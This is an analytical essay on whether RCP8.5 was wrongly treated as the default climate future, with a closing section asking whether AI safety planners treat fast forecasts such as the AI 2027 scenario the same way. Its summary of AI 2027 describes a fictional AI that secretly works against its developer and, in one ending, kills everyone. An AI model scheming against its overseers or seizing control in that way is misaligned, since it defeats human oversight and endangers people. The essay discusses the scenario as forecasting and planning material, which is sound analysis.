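*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), a later study, gives a much lower figure. It uses probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future, which include the climate policies that experts expect governments to adopt. Emissions in 2100 exceed those in SSP5-8.5 in well under 1% of cases, and even at the 95th percentile they are 53 billion tonnes a year lower. This study answers a different question from the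 other two because it includes likely policies, which can make an otherwise fairly likely future very unlikely. Someone choosing the height of a sea wall needs an estimate that includes those policies.

### The judgment of April 2026

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They also dropped many of the old low-emission pathways, because emissions hadn't fallen after 2020 as those pathways assumed.

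They consider a scenario plausible if its likelihood is non-negligible, but they don't quantify that threshold or the likelihood of any scenario. They call plausibility a subjective judgment and accept that the real future may fall outside their range.

Pielke says the authors also judged SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the old scenarios, implausible. In the passage, they name only SSP5-8.5. But they designed their new High scenario to have emissions "as high as plausible", and SSP3-7.0 has higher emissions than that, so Pielke's claim is a reasonable inference.

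In the High scenario, governments roll back their current climate policies. Countries become more nationalist and stop cooperating, interest in fossil fuels revives, and solar and wind power stop getting cheaper, perhaps because the materials are scarce or hard to trade. The modellers found that a rich, fast-growing world could produce similar emissions, but they preferred the fragmented one because its people would find it harder to adapt to climate change, which makes it more useful for studying severe impacts. They write that High is "clearly" neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

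The April paper used placeholder emissions for these scenarios while the detailed modelling was under way, and the final numbers were lower. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, added up the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in the archive published with the April paper. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, also included land use, and used the database the project released in September.

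| Scenario | Fossil CO2 to 2100, billion tonnes (Pielke) | Net CO2 including land use, 2024–2100, billion tonnes (Hausfather) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSP5-8.5 | 7,380 | About 7,600 |
| High, April draft | 4,349 | – |
| High, final | 3,438 | 3,820 |
| Medium, final | 2,528 | 2,814 |

The final High scenario has 47% of SSP5-8.5's emissions by Pielke's count and 50% by Hausfather's. By 2100 it emits about 55 billion tonnes a year, which is roughly a third more than today but less than half as much as SSP5-8.5.

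Hausfather also ran the highest scenario from each of the last four rounds through the same simple climate model. The first three, from 2000 to the late 2010s, led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.3°C for the new one.

The final version of the High scenario has a fifth less fossil carbon dioxide than the draft, but almost the same projected warming. Dayboro Weather Research's *The Quiet Revision, Part Two* (2026), a post on an Australian blog sceptical of mainstream climate science, gives 3.43°C for the draft and 3.45°C for the final version. The writer suspects that researchers are reluctant to let the temperature fall, but offers no direct evidence. The post also reports that the two versions used different calibrations of the climate model, and notes that gases other than carbon dioxide may have changed. Either could explain the result. Researchers are now running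 the scenarios in full climate models, which will give a better answer.

### Was it ever plausible?

Liebreich welcomed the April judgment but objected to the suggestion that RCP8.5 had only recently become implausible. He calls this suggestion a fig leaf for people who kept using the scenario for a decade too long. He thinks it was implausible from the moment it was developed, and Pielke agrees.

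Liebreich argues that the scenario came from a period when China's coal use was rising by more than 10% a year, and that it should have been abandoned in 2006, when China set a target to cut the energy used per unit of output by 20% in five years. He says this ended the surge almost immediately. But China's coal use kept growing strongly until about 2013, so in 2011 it was less obvious than he suggests that the boom was ending.

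Hausfather and colleagues stress that, at the time, global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive, and there were hardly any electric cars. They say RCP8.5 was always meant as a worst case, and concede that its tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. But they think emissions could well have doubled, and that this no longer looks likely because of climate policy and cheaper clean energy.

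Both sides agree that RCP8.5 was never the likely future. They disagree more about how much of the improved outlook is real. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the draft of the new Medium scenario, which continues current policies. Hausfather and colleagues count only part of that difference as progress, because the world was probably never on the RCP8.5 path. They measure progress from the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's latest database, which is about 3.5°C. The Medium draft reaches 2.8°C, so about 0.7°C is progress. The other 1°C comes only from using an extreme scenario as the baseline.

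The 0.7°C estimate is uncertain because an average of the scenarios researchers chose to write isn't necessarily what would have happened. The database also dates from 2022, so some of its scenarios already include cheaper clean energy, which would make the estimate too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that analyses governments' climate policies, lowered its projection of warming under existing policies by 1°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

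In the survey by Ho and colleagues, the typical specialist in 2016 thought that a world with mild policies had an even chance of emitting more than 54 billion tonnes in 2100. Ten years later, the scenario designed to be as high as plausible emits 55 billion. The specialists' midpoint for a world without serious climate policy is now close to the top of the whole range. This also suggests that a good part of the drop in the range is real, unless the specialists of 2016 were themselves too pessimistic about coal.

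RCP8.5 may have been implausible from the start, but the two sides disagree about this. The price of solar panels in 2020 was unknown in 2011, so a reasonable person could have called the scenario plausible then and changed their mind later. But the amount of coal in the ground hasn't changed. If Ritchie and Dowlatabadi are right that most of it was never worth extracting, the scenario was always implausible and its designers overlooked the problem. The three reasons that Van Vuuren and colleagues give all rest on things that, like solar prices, were unknown in 2011. They cite Ritchie and Dowlatabadi among the scenario's critics, but don't list coal supply as a reason.

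By their own test, a 5% chance would surely count as non-negligible. Towns build defences against floods with much lower odds. If the specialists' estimate was sound, RCP8.5 was plausible in 2016 as a worst case for a world with weak climate policy. The coal evidence is a good reason to think the true chance was lower, but it can't settle the question, because nobody knows how much of the world's coal would become worth mining over a century of rising demand.

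### High warming from lower emissions

Lower emissions don't rule out high temperatures. The land and oceans now absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but warming can weaken this uptake. Warmer soils release carbon faster, drought and fire kill trees, thawing permafrost gives off carbon dioxide and methane, and warmer water holds less dissolved gas. Through these carbon-cycle feedbacks, more carbon stays in the air and causes more warming.

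If 60% of the High scenario's 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide stayed in the air instead of half, the atmosphere would gain as much as it would from emissions of nearly 4,600 billion tonnes with half staying. That is a large effect, but it isn't enough to recreate SSP5-8.5, which has emissions of 7,600 billion tonnes. To match half of that amount, practically all of the High scenario's carbon dioxide would have to stay in the air.

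Temperatures could also get high if the climate responds more strongly than expected to the gas that stays in the atmosphere. Hausfather's simulations vary both how much gas stays and how strongly the climate responds. In the High scenario, they give a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C of warming in 2100, and the top of that range is close to the central estimate for SSP5-8.5. In the Medium scenario, the chance of reaching 4°C by then is about 3%.

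In earlier rounds, the main climate models left out most of the uncertainty about feedbacks, because modelling groups all used the same preset concentrations of carbon dioxide. A model in which forests died back had as much carbon dioxide in its air as one in which they thrived. In the new round, most models will start from emissions and calculate the concentration. This will probably widen the range of projected warming for each scenario, even though the range of emissions has narrowed.

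A very hot outcome of this kind wouldn't vindicate RCP8.5 because, as Liebreich points out, temperatures above what the models projected are evidence about how the climate responds, not about how much coal people will burn. Researchers can still study what 4.4°C would do to harvests in 2100 by pairing the High scenario with a sensitive climate. The crops would face about the same heat as in the middle of the SSP5-8.5 range, but with much less carbon dioxide in the air, which matters because carbon dioxide helps many plants grow.

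Warming also continues after 2100 for as long as emissions do. In Hausfather's simulations, the High scenario has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and a 20% chance of passing 5°C. Even the Medium scenario has a 25% chance of passing 4°C by then.

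## What did using RCP8.5 as the default cost, and what did it achieve?

In any given year, the four main maize-growing regions have a 7% chance of losing more than a tenth of their production if the world warms by 2°C, and an 86% chance if it warms by 4°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites these figures to argue that researchers should study severe warming more. The figures also show how much the choice of scenario can change a result.

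The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that RCP8.5 would lead to 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century. A maize study based on RCP8.5 would therefore project such losses in at least six years out of seven. In the draft of the new Medium scenario, which assumes current policies continue, the world warms by 2.8°C. A straight line between the two maize figures puts such losses at about two years in five (39%) at that temperature, though this is only a rough guide because damage rarely rises in proportion to warming.

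A researcher can correctly write that harvests would fall this far in six years out of seven if the world warmed by 4°C, but it is a mistake to leave out that condition and call the result business as usual.

### Findings that needed RCP8.5 to be the expected future

Some published findings depended on labeling RCP8.5 the default. The 2018 US assessment measured the effect of climate policy from RCP8.5, which roughly doubled the apparent effect. For the same reason, Hausfather and colleagues count only about 0.7°C of the apparent 1.7°C of avoided warming as real.

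Pielke (2026) says in *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios* that tens of thousands of papers use RCP8.5 as the reference and a lower pathway as the result of climate policy, though he doesn't explain how he counted them. He also notes that the 2011 paper introducing the four pathways classed three of them as baselines, with RCP4.5 as very low, RCP6.0 as medium and RCP8.5 as very high. Researchers using that classification could have reported the damage without climate policy as a range from RCP4.5 to RCP8.5. But the model runs behind RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 included climate policy, so most users saw RCP8.5 as the only baseline and the other three pathways as policy cases.

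RCP8.5 also took up a lot of attention. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) report in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 account for roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent volumes on climate impacts. That focus leaves planners with fewer results for a middle scenario, though it doesn't make any single study wrong.

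### Hazard notices on the Kāpiti Coast

The best-documented effect on decisions comes from New Zealand. The country's national adaptation plan recommends using the middle-of-the-road SSP2-4.5 and the fossil-fuelled SSP5-8.5, alongside a wider range of scenarios, for detailed hazard assessments out to 2130. The Ministry for the Environment (2026) confirmed this advice on 23 April, in reply to a member of the public who asked whether councils should use RCP8.5 to map sea level rise.

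The council on the Kāpiti Coast, north of Wellington, hired the engineering firm Jacobs to assess coastal hazards. Residents then found hazard notices on the council's property files, which buyers read before a sale. In a documentary that Pielke quotes, one resident blames the notices for falling house prices and soaring insurance premiums. This is one person's account, and neither Pielke nor the resident separates the effect of the notices from other influences on house prices.

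Breaking Views' opinion piece *New Zealand is planning for a climate future scientists now reject* (2026) reports that Jacobs, using assumptions based on SSP5-8.5, identified thousands of homes at risk. The coastal scientist Willem de Lange used scenarios closer to the likely outcome and found 44. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the scenario, because de Lange may have changed the method as well as the emissions.

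Van Vuuren, one of the scenario designers, told a New Zealand interviewer that a homeowner could find it useful to know about a risk in 2150. But he thought it "completely unfair" for something so distant and uncertain to determine so much of a house's value when a mortgage lasts about 30 years. Such a mortgage taken out in 2026 would end in 2056, 74 years before the national plan's horizon ends in 2130. A water treatment works or a new suburb could still be there in 2130, so its planners have a much better reason to look at the high case.

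On 1 July 2026 the minister for climate change, Simon Watts, wrote to every council, warning that reliance on high-end scenarios might be imposing "unnecessary costs" on ratepayers (Watts 2026, *Letter from Minister Watts regarding climate change assumptions in council planning*). He called the two 8.5 scenarios useful for stress testing but said councils shouldn't automatically treat them as the central future. He asked each council to state which scenario was its main planning assumption, explain why, and disclose how much the higher-end assumptions added to its costs. According to the news site interest.co.nz, he also ordered officials to take stock of what councils were doing. These requests suggest that the government didn't yet know how large any unnecessary costs were.

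Two weeks later, the councils' association replied that it knew of no evidence that councils widely relied on high-end scenarios inappropriately (LGNZ, 2026). It pointed out that central government's own guidance had encouraged councils to consider SSP5-8.5 in certain circumstances, and that councils can be sued over their decisions. A council that departed from national guidance would presumably struggle to defend itself in court if its area then flooded. LGNZ also argued that changing the scenario wouldn't save much, because the country spends far less on resilience than on recovering from disasters. Both sides could be right, since a country can spend too little on flood protection overall and still put warnings on houses that don't need them.

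### RCP8.5 in American politics

Project 2025, a conservative policy programme for a second Trump term, listed RCP8.5 among the "unrealistic climate scenarios" that the US Environmental Protection Agency should stop using on the president's first day. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) traces the political attacks from Project 2025 onwards.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order on scientific standards, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), lists RCP8.5 among its examples of federal agencies using science in a misleading way. It objects that agencies used the scenario to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming case, although scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Scientists had given that warning, but calling a scenario "higher" doesn't present it as likely. The 2018 assessment, published during Trump's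 first term, would have been a better example because officials did use RCP8.5 as the reference in it, but the order doesn't mention it.

The order requires federal employees to be open about how likely their scenarios are. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. The openness requirement is a sensible remedy for mislabelling. The limit on unlikely scenarios could allow stress tests or rule out most of them, depending on who decides what is pertinent.

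The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) goes further and claims that agencies used RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry. The executive order names no such policy. Even Pielke, who had campaigned against the scenario for years, wrote in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?* (Pielke, 2025) that the order's description of it fell short of the gold standard and perhaps even of a bronze one.

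A year later, after the scenario designers had published their judgment, Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social media platform. He wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and he accused Democrats of using climate alarmism to scare Americans and fund bogus research.

McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC, which Trump presumably meant, doesn't produce scenarios and hadn't published anything calling one wrong. They also point out that RCP8.5 was never a prediction, so it couldn't turn out to be a false one. Several newspapers still repeated the claim that the scenario was the IPCC's.

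Scientists also disputed what the change meant. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, a co-author of the new scenarios, said it had been plausible in 2010 but the world had since made it implausible by curbing emissions growth. These statements can easily sound contradictory, but they are compatible because an outcome can be plausible without being likely. Smith added that the low end of the range had gone too, since no scenario now limits warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot.

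In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026) credited climate action for the change, as Smith had. But a good part of the apparent improvement comes from measuring it against an extreme baseline.

*RCP8.5 Update* (Rice, 2026) quotes Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, calling the political version of events "bad faith BS". On the blog RealClimate (2026), Schmidt described a "collective shrug" among climate modellers, who know that lower emissions can still lead to similar impacts. In *BAU wow wow* (Schmidt, 2020), he was already happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive". He is right about modelling, because the label doesn't enter the calculation, but the label matters a lot more to someone whose house is on a hazard map.

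In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed to amend the 2023 national climate assessment. According to Frazin (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, it told agencies not to present the worst case as the likely or central future, use it as a baseline, or regard it as relevant to policy. Most climate scientists would accept nearly all of this. The problem is the instruction to treat the worst case as irrelevant to policy, because a severe case can matter for policy even if it is unlikely. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, see the proposal as part of a wider retreat from precaution, and California's attorney general asked the government to withdraw it.

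The damage to credibility has limits. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. The agency had first planned to cite a government report that played down the dangers of climate change, but *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) reports that the final rule left the report out. The agency argued instead that the law gave it no authority to set greenhouse gas standards. So the administration's biggest reversal of climate policy didn't rest on RCP8.5 or on any dispute about climate science.

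It is also hard to believe that Trump would have supported climate policy if researchers had used a different scenario. But the label gave opponents an accusation that was partly true, and it has made some critics suspicious of anything that resembles RCP8.5. When Wallace-Wells and Hausfather wrote about the risk of high warming under the new scenarios, Pielke called it a Trojan horse for bringing the old one back.

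### The case for studying severe warming

High scenarios make the effects of greenhouse gases easier to detect, and they also show how much warming it takes for parts of the climate system to break down. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to lose ice irreversibly at about 2°C of warming. Parts of the much larger East Antarctic sheet follow at 6 to 9°C, eventually adding more than 40 metres to sea level. Simulations that stopped at 3°C would reach only the first of these thresholds.

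These results don't depend on how likely RCP8.5 is. If carbon-cycle feedbacks warm the world by 4°C despite lower emissions, a study of ice or maize at that level of warming will still be useful.

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected severe outcomes. They cite text-mining studies which found that IPCC reports give too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, relative to its likelihood, and that coverage has shifted towards 2°C and below. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports dealt with catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues blame this neglect on the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, which drew research towards those temperatures, and on a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist.

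They also appeal to minimax, a rule for decisions under deep uncertainty that ranks policies by their worst outcomes. A planner can't use it without knowing what those outcomes are. But minimax ignores probability, so a town that followed it would build its flood wall for the highest flood on the engineer's list, however unlikely. Whoever wrote the list would effectively choose the height of the wall. If planners use minimax, it is therefore very important that somebody removes implausible cases from the list.

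Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that researchers neglect them, because the 8.5 scenarios appear so often in the IPCC's reports. They proposed SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high case. That scenario leads to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, and published estimates of the damage range from roughly 2 to 15% of the world economy in 2100. Even in a pessimistic scenario for growth, income per head more than doubles in most countries by then. If income doubled and climate damage took 15% of it, people would still be 70% richer than today.

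Their other argument was that exaggerated fears do harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In an international survey, 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change hurt their daily lives. These harms are real, but they are weak evidence against RCP8.5. The population policies had nothing to do with the scenario, and the survey doesn't show how many respondents would have been less distressed by a forecast of 3°C of warming than by one of 5°C.

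In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 or SSP3-7.0 appear unlikely. But they objected that counting mentions of a scenario doesn't measure research on catastrophe. A catastrophe could start with emissions, the climate's response, the physical impacts, the fragility of societies or the way people react. If each of the five had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). The 1% is only an illustration, and with 0.1% the overall chance falls to about 0.5%.

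They are right that mentions of RCP8.5 are a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. A typical study might combine RCP8.5's emissions with an average climate response and report the average change in crop yields. Burgess and colleagues would count its mentions of RCP8.5 as attention to catastrophe, although it doesn't cover export bans, famine or war. So researchers could overuse extreme emissions scenarios and still study catastrophes too little. Making RCP8.5 the default may even have hidden this gap, because the literature already seemed to cover the worst case.

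*Climate Endgame* itself shows how easily researchers can misdescribe scenarios. Kemp and colleagues write that around 2 billion people "are expected to live" in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. That figure combines SSP3's high population with the emissions of SSP3-7.0, which are higher than those in any of the new scenarios. Elsewhere they call SSP3-7.0 "middle-of-the-road", which is the name for SSP2. They also write that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5 "35% more likely", but the study they cite put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 at over 35%.

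### What can't be measured

No study shows how climate policy would have differed if researchers had used another default. Showing this would require comparing our world with a similar one in which the 2011 scenarios stopped at 7 watts per square metre. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Kemp and colleagues suggest that knowing the worst can spur action, as fear of nuclear winter prompted action on disarmament in the 1980s. Hausfather and Peters warned in 2020 that overstating extreme outcomes could lead to defeatism. Kemp and colleagues say the evidence on whether fearful or hopeful messages work better is mixed, even across meta-analyses.

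If fear of RCP8.5 sped up climate policy, it helped make the scenario implausible, which would be a large benefit. But solar power could have become cheap without that fear. Nobody has a sound basis for quantifying either possibility.

### Which costs came from the label?

If everyone had called RCP8.5 a high-end stress test from the start, the maize and ice sheet results would be the same. Researchers would still have spent computing time and attention on an extreme case at the expense of middle ones, though probably less than they did, since some of them chose the scenario because they took it for the world's expected path.

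If RCP8.5 had not been the default, the inflated estimates of what policy achieves would mostly have disappeared, because they came from using it as the baseline. The political attacks would have continued, but critics could not truthfully have accused people of presenting an unlikely future as the expected one.

The Kāpiti notices are harder to attribute to the use of RCP8.5 as the default. The ministry described SSP5-8.5 as a scenario of fossil-fuel-intensive development, not as business as usual, and recommended using it together with a middle scenario. But councils apparently had no shared rule for how much a severe case in 2130 should count against a house for sale today, and an accurate name for the scenario wouldn't have fixed that. LGNZ is now asking the government for national risk thresholds.

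## Do AI safety funders and researchers treat the fastest forecasts as the default?

The closest equivalent to RCP8.5 in AI safety is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

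It is probably the best-known AI scenario, but people can discuss a scenario constantly without budgeting for it.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. Each system helps develop the next, so progress accelerates. AI 2027 tracks this with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes ten weeks' worth of progress on algorithms in one week. Computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress, keeps growing at its normal rate, so AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

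| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Helps OpenBrain's researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, leaving most human staff with little to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |
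| December 2027 | Does every cognitive task much better than the best humans | – |

China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027 and is about two months behind by the autumn, so OpenBrain's executives fear that a pause would let China take the lead. In September the safety team finds signs that the newest AI is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

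AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee decides to keep racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control, though a small group ends up with most of the power. Its authors prefer slowing down to racing but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

### How likely did its authors think it was?

*AI 2027* calls its story the authors' "best guess" in the introduction and gives predictive accuracy as their goal, which is more than RCP8.5's designers ever claimed for their scenario. A reader of the introduction could reasonably conclude that the authors thought superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027.

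According to a reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, everyone who wrote AI 2027 thought the most likely year for AI that codes better than any human was roughly 2027, and each gave at least about a 20% chance of getting it by then. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as fast.

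The 20% is only for coding, and the scenario also needs AI to get from there to superintelligence in nine months. "AI 2027" describes its pace of progress in 2027 as roughly a median guess, and says the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Giving that pace even odds puts the chance of both the early date and the fast takeoff at about 10% if the two are independent, rising to 20% if an early date always brings a fast takeoff. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had a new model, which gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

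When the AI 2027 team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2027. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the date because 2027 was still his mode, the single year he considered most likely. Lifland's median was 2038 when the drafting began and 2031 when the scenario came out, according to the AI Futures Project. Part of the problem is similar to that of climate scenarios, which also took so long to produce that conditions changed in the meantime.

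In January 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year" and complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied it was confident about 2027. Several newspapers had also attributed the dates on its forecasting website to Kokotajlo, although the site showed results from Lifland's assumptions by default. The group had mentioned its uncertainty several times in the original text, and in November 2025 it added a note about the mode to the online introduction. The foreword to the PDF edition doesn't have that note, but it is more cautious than the title and says only that it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

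One author also described the scenario as "a conservative position where the trends don't change", according to *Inference Magazine*'s *Review: AI 2027*. That description is very close to "business as usual", and "conservative" is as ambiguous here as in the paper that introduced RCP8.5.

It also isn't quite accurate, because the scenario needs a trend to speed up. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can handle by how long they would take a skilled person. Since 2024 this length had doubled about every four months. At that rate, an AI that could do four-hour tasks at the start of 2026 would manage 32-hour tasks by the end of the year. The reviewer reports that in the analysis behind *AI 2027*, it reaches tasks of two years and seven months. *AI 2027* forecasts this acceleration chiefly because each doubling might be easier than the last, but the reviewer calls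 the March 2027 date "aggressive" and thinks the coding milestone could come at any time from 2027 to 2035.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its expectations back towards the date in its scenario *AI 2027*, which it now seems to think is about right. On 10 November 2026 it published an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period when AI improves itself faster and faster. RCP8.5, by contrast, only became less likely as it aged.

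### What the forecasts hold fixed

RCP8.5 includes no climate policy, while *AI 2027* includes many government actions, such as tighter export controls on chips, cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, and a Chinese programme that merges the country's AI companies. But nobody deliberately slows AI down before the committee makes its choice in late 2027. The authors meant this as a prediction. The AI Futures Project, on its page about a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, calls major government intervention unlikely before somebody builds an AI that can do the work of a research engineer.

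The group has since turned the prediction into an assumption, announcing in its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts now describe what happens if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". It admitted that it had previously been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about such delays, and some were assuming there would be none. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the earlier dates included the chance of a slowdown, a problem climate researchers also had with the word "baseline".

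The difference matters for planning. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and there is a 25% chance that governments or companies delay it past 2030 (both numbers are invented). The chance that it arrives by 2030 is then 37.5% (0.5 × 0.75), and a funder deciding whether to start a five-year training programme should use that number. A funder that pays for a campaign to slow AI down needs a different baseline, which is the chance of arrival by 2030 without its own campaign but with everyone else's efforts. That chance is between 37.5% and 50%.

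The AI Futures Project's own work shows why a full-speed forecast can be useful. In the second half of 2026 the group published several proposals for controlling the pace of AI, starting with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of. To work out how long such a proposal would delay AI development, the group has to know how fast AI would develop without it. A full-speed forecast is a proper baseline for that comparison, and using one is a mistake only when someone treats its date as the expected one.

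Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, doubts in a comment there that AI can have a proper baseline. He imagines an asteroid on course for Earth that people are certain to divert. The chance of an impact is zero, but someone still has to divert the asteroid, so the useful number is the risk if nobody acts. Sharpe thinks one can work out a similar number for climate change by imagining a world where nobody has a reason to cut emissions. But if nobody acts on AI, there is no AI and no risk. Forecasters therefore imagine companies that make AI more capable without making it safer. Sharpe calls this hopelessly unrealistic, because AI that does what its users want is a better product, so companies work on control anyway.

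Sharpe oversimplifies the climate case. Government subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, so it isn't obvious whether solar power would be cheap in a world without climate policy. But the point about AI is a good one, and it has some support from Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's own forecasters. In the August update, he thought it plausible that the main obstacle to automating coding would become poor reasoning and poor alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its developers intend. If so, a world with no safety research might automate coding later, because its AI would be too unreliable to use. Developing AI "as fast as possible" would then already include a good deal of safety work.

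This is a bigger problem for estimating harm than for estimating dates. Forecasters can agree on roughly what full speed means and estimate when each milestone would arrive. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe "without intervention", they would also have to decide how much of the safety work that companies do for commercial reasons counts as intervention. Climate researchers deciding what counted as intervention could at least argue about a list of laws.

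### What people expect, and what they do about it

The forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the AI Futures Project collected in December 2025 span almost a century. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI academics, surveyed in 2023 | All human occupations can be fully automated | Median of 2116 |
| AI academics, surveyed in 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Median of 2047 |
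| The forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold | AGI | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AGI | 2027 or 2028 |

The academics' answers are three years old and hard to interpret, since the two milestones sound similar but have medians 69 years apart. Most of these academics also don't work on safety. Still, the earliest dates in the table come from the companies building AI, and they are earlier than the dates Kokotajlo gave at the time.

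OpenAI has an "internal goal" of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. These statements are weak evidence about safety planning, because a goal isn't a forecast and a company may announce an early date mainly to keep its staff working quickly. But a company's safety staff have good reason to work to its schedule even if they doubt it, because their work has to be ready when the AI is.

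Safety researchers outside the companies don't simply adopt these dates. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true. By its criteria, the prediction is clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

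The AI Futures Project's forecasters also allow for late arrival. In August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI would take over all of a leading company's coding by January 2030, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that AI will not have done so by January 2035, even if nobody slows it down.

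A clear example of planning around the fast case is *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025 by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research. Hobbhahn asked what to do if AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, assuming that nobody is willing to stop racing and that governments make no major changes to AI regulation. This was Hobbhahn's median timeline, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Hobbhahn asked readers who expected later dates to treat 2027 as at least plausible, with more than a 10% chance, and concluded that there should be a plan for it.

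This is a good argument for having a plan, but it doesn't justify making the fast case the planning baseline, because a 10% chance of that case leaves up to a 90% chance of something else.

Hobbhahn also worried that so few detailed plans for the fast case were public, and proposed that a funder pay for a prize for the best one. This is evidence that the field as a whole was not yet planning on 2027, though it is only one researcher's impression and predates *AI 2027*.

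After that, the scenario reached many of the people who make decisions about AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended reading it. Participants in the role-playing exercise have included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, just after a US company has built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it, and the players decide what to do next. It is a stress test, but the group also says it starts there because this is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, so participants may leave thinking they have rehearsed the expected future.

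Like RCP8.5, *AI 2027* benefited from a shortage of alternatives. In 2025 there were few month-by-month accounts of how AI might overtake humans. *AI 2027* treated this as a gap and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, was working on a set of scenarios at the same time. It started from 25 factors that might shape AI and compared this step to the way researchers built the climate storylines. But a set of scenarios is harder to retell than a single story.

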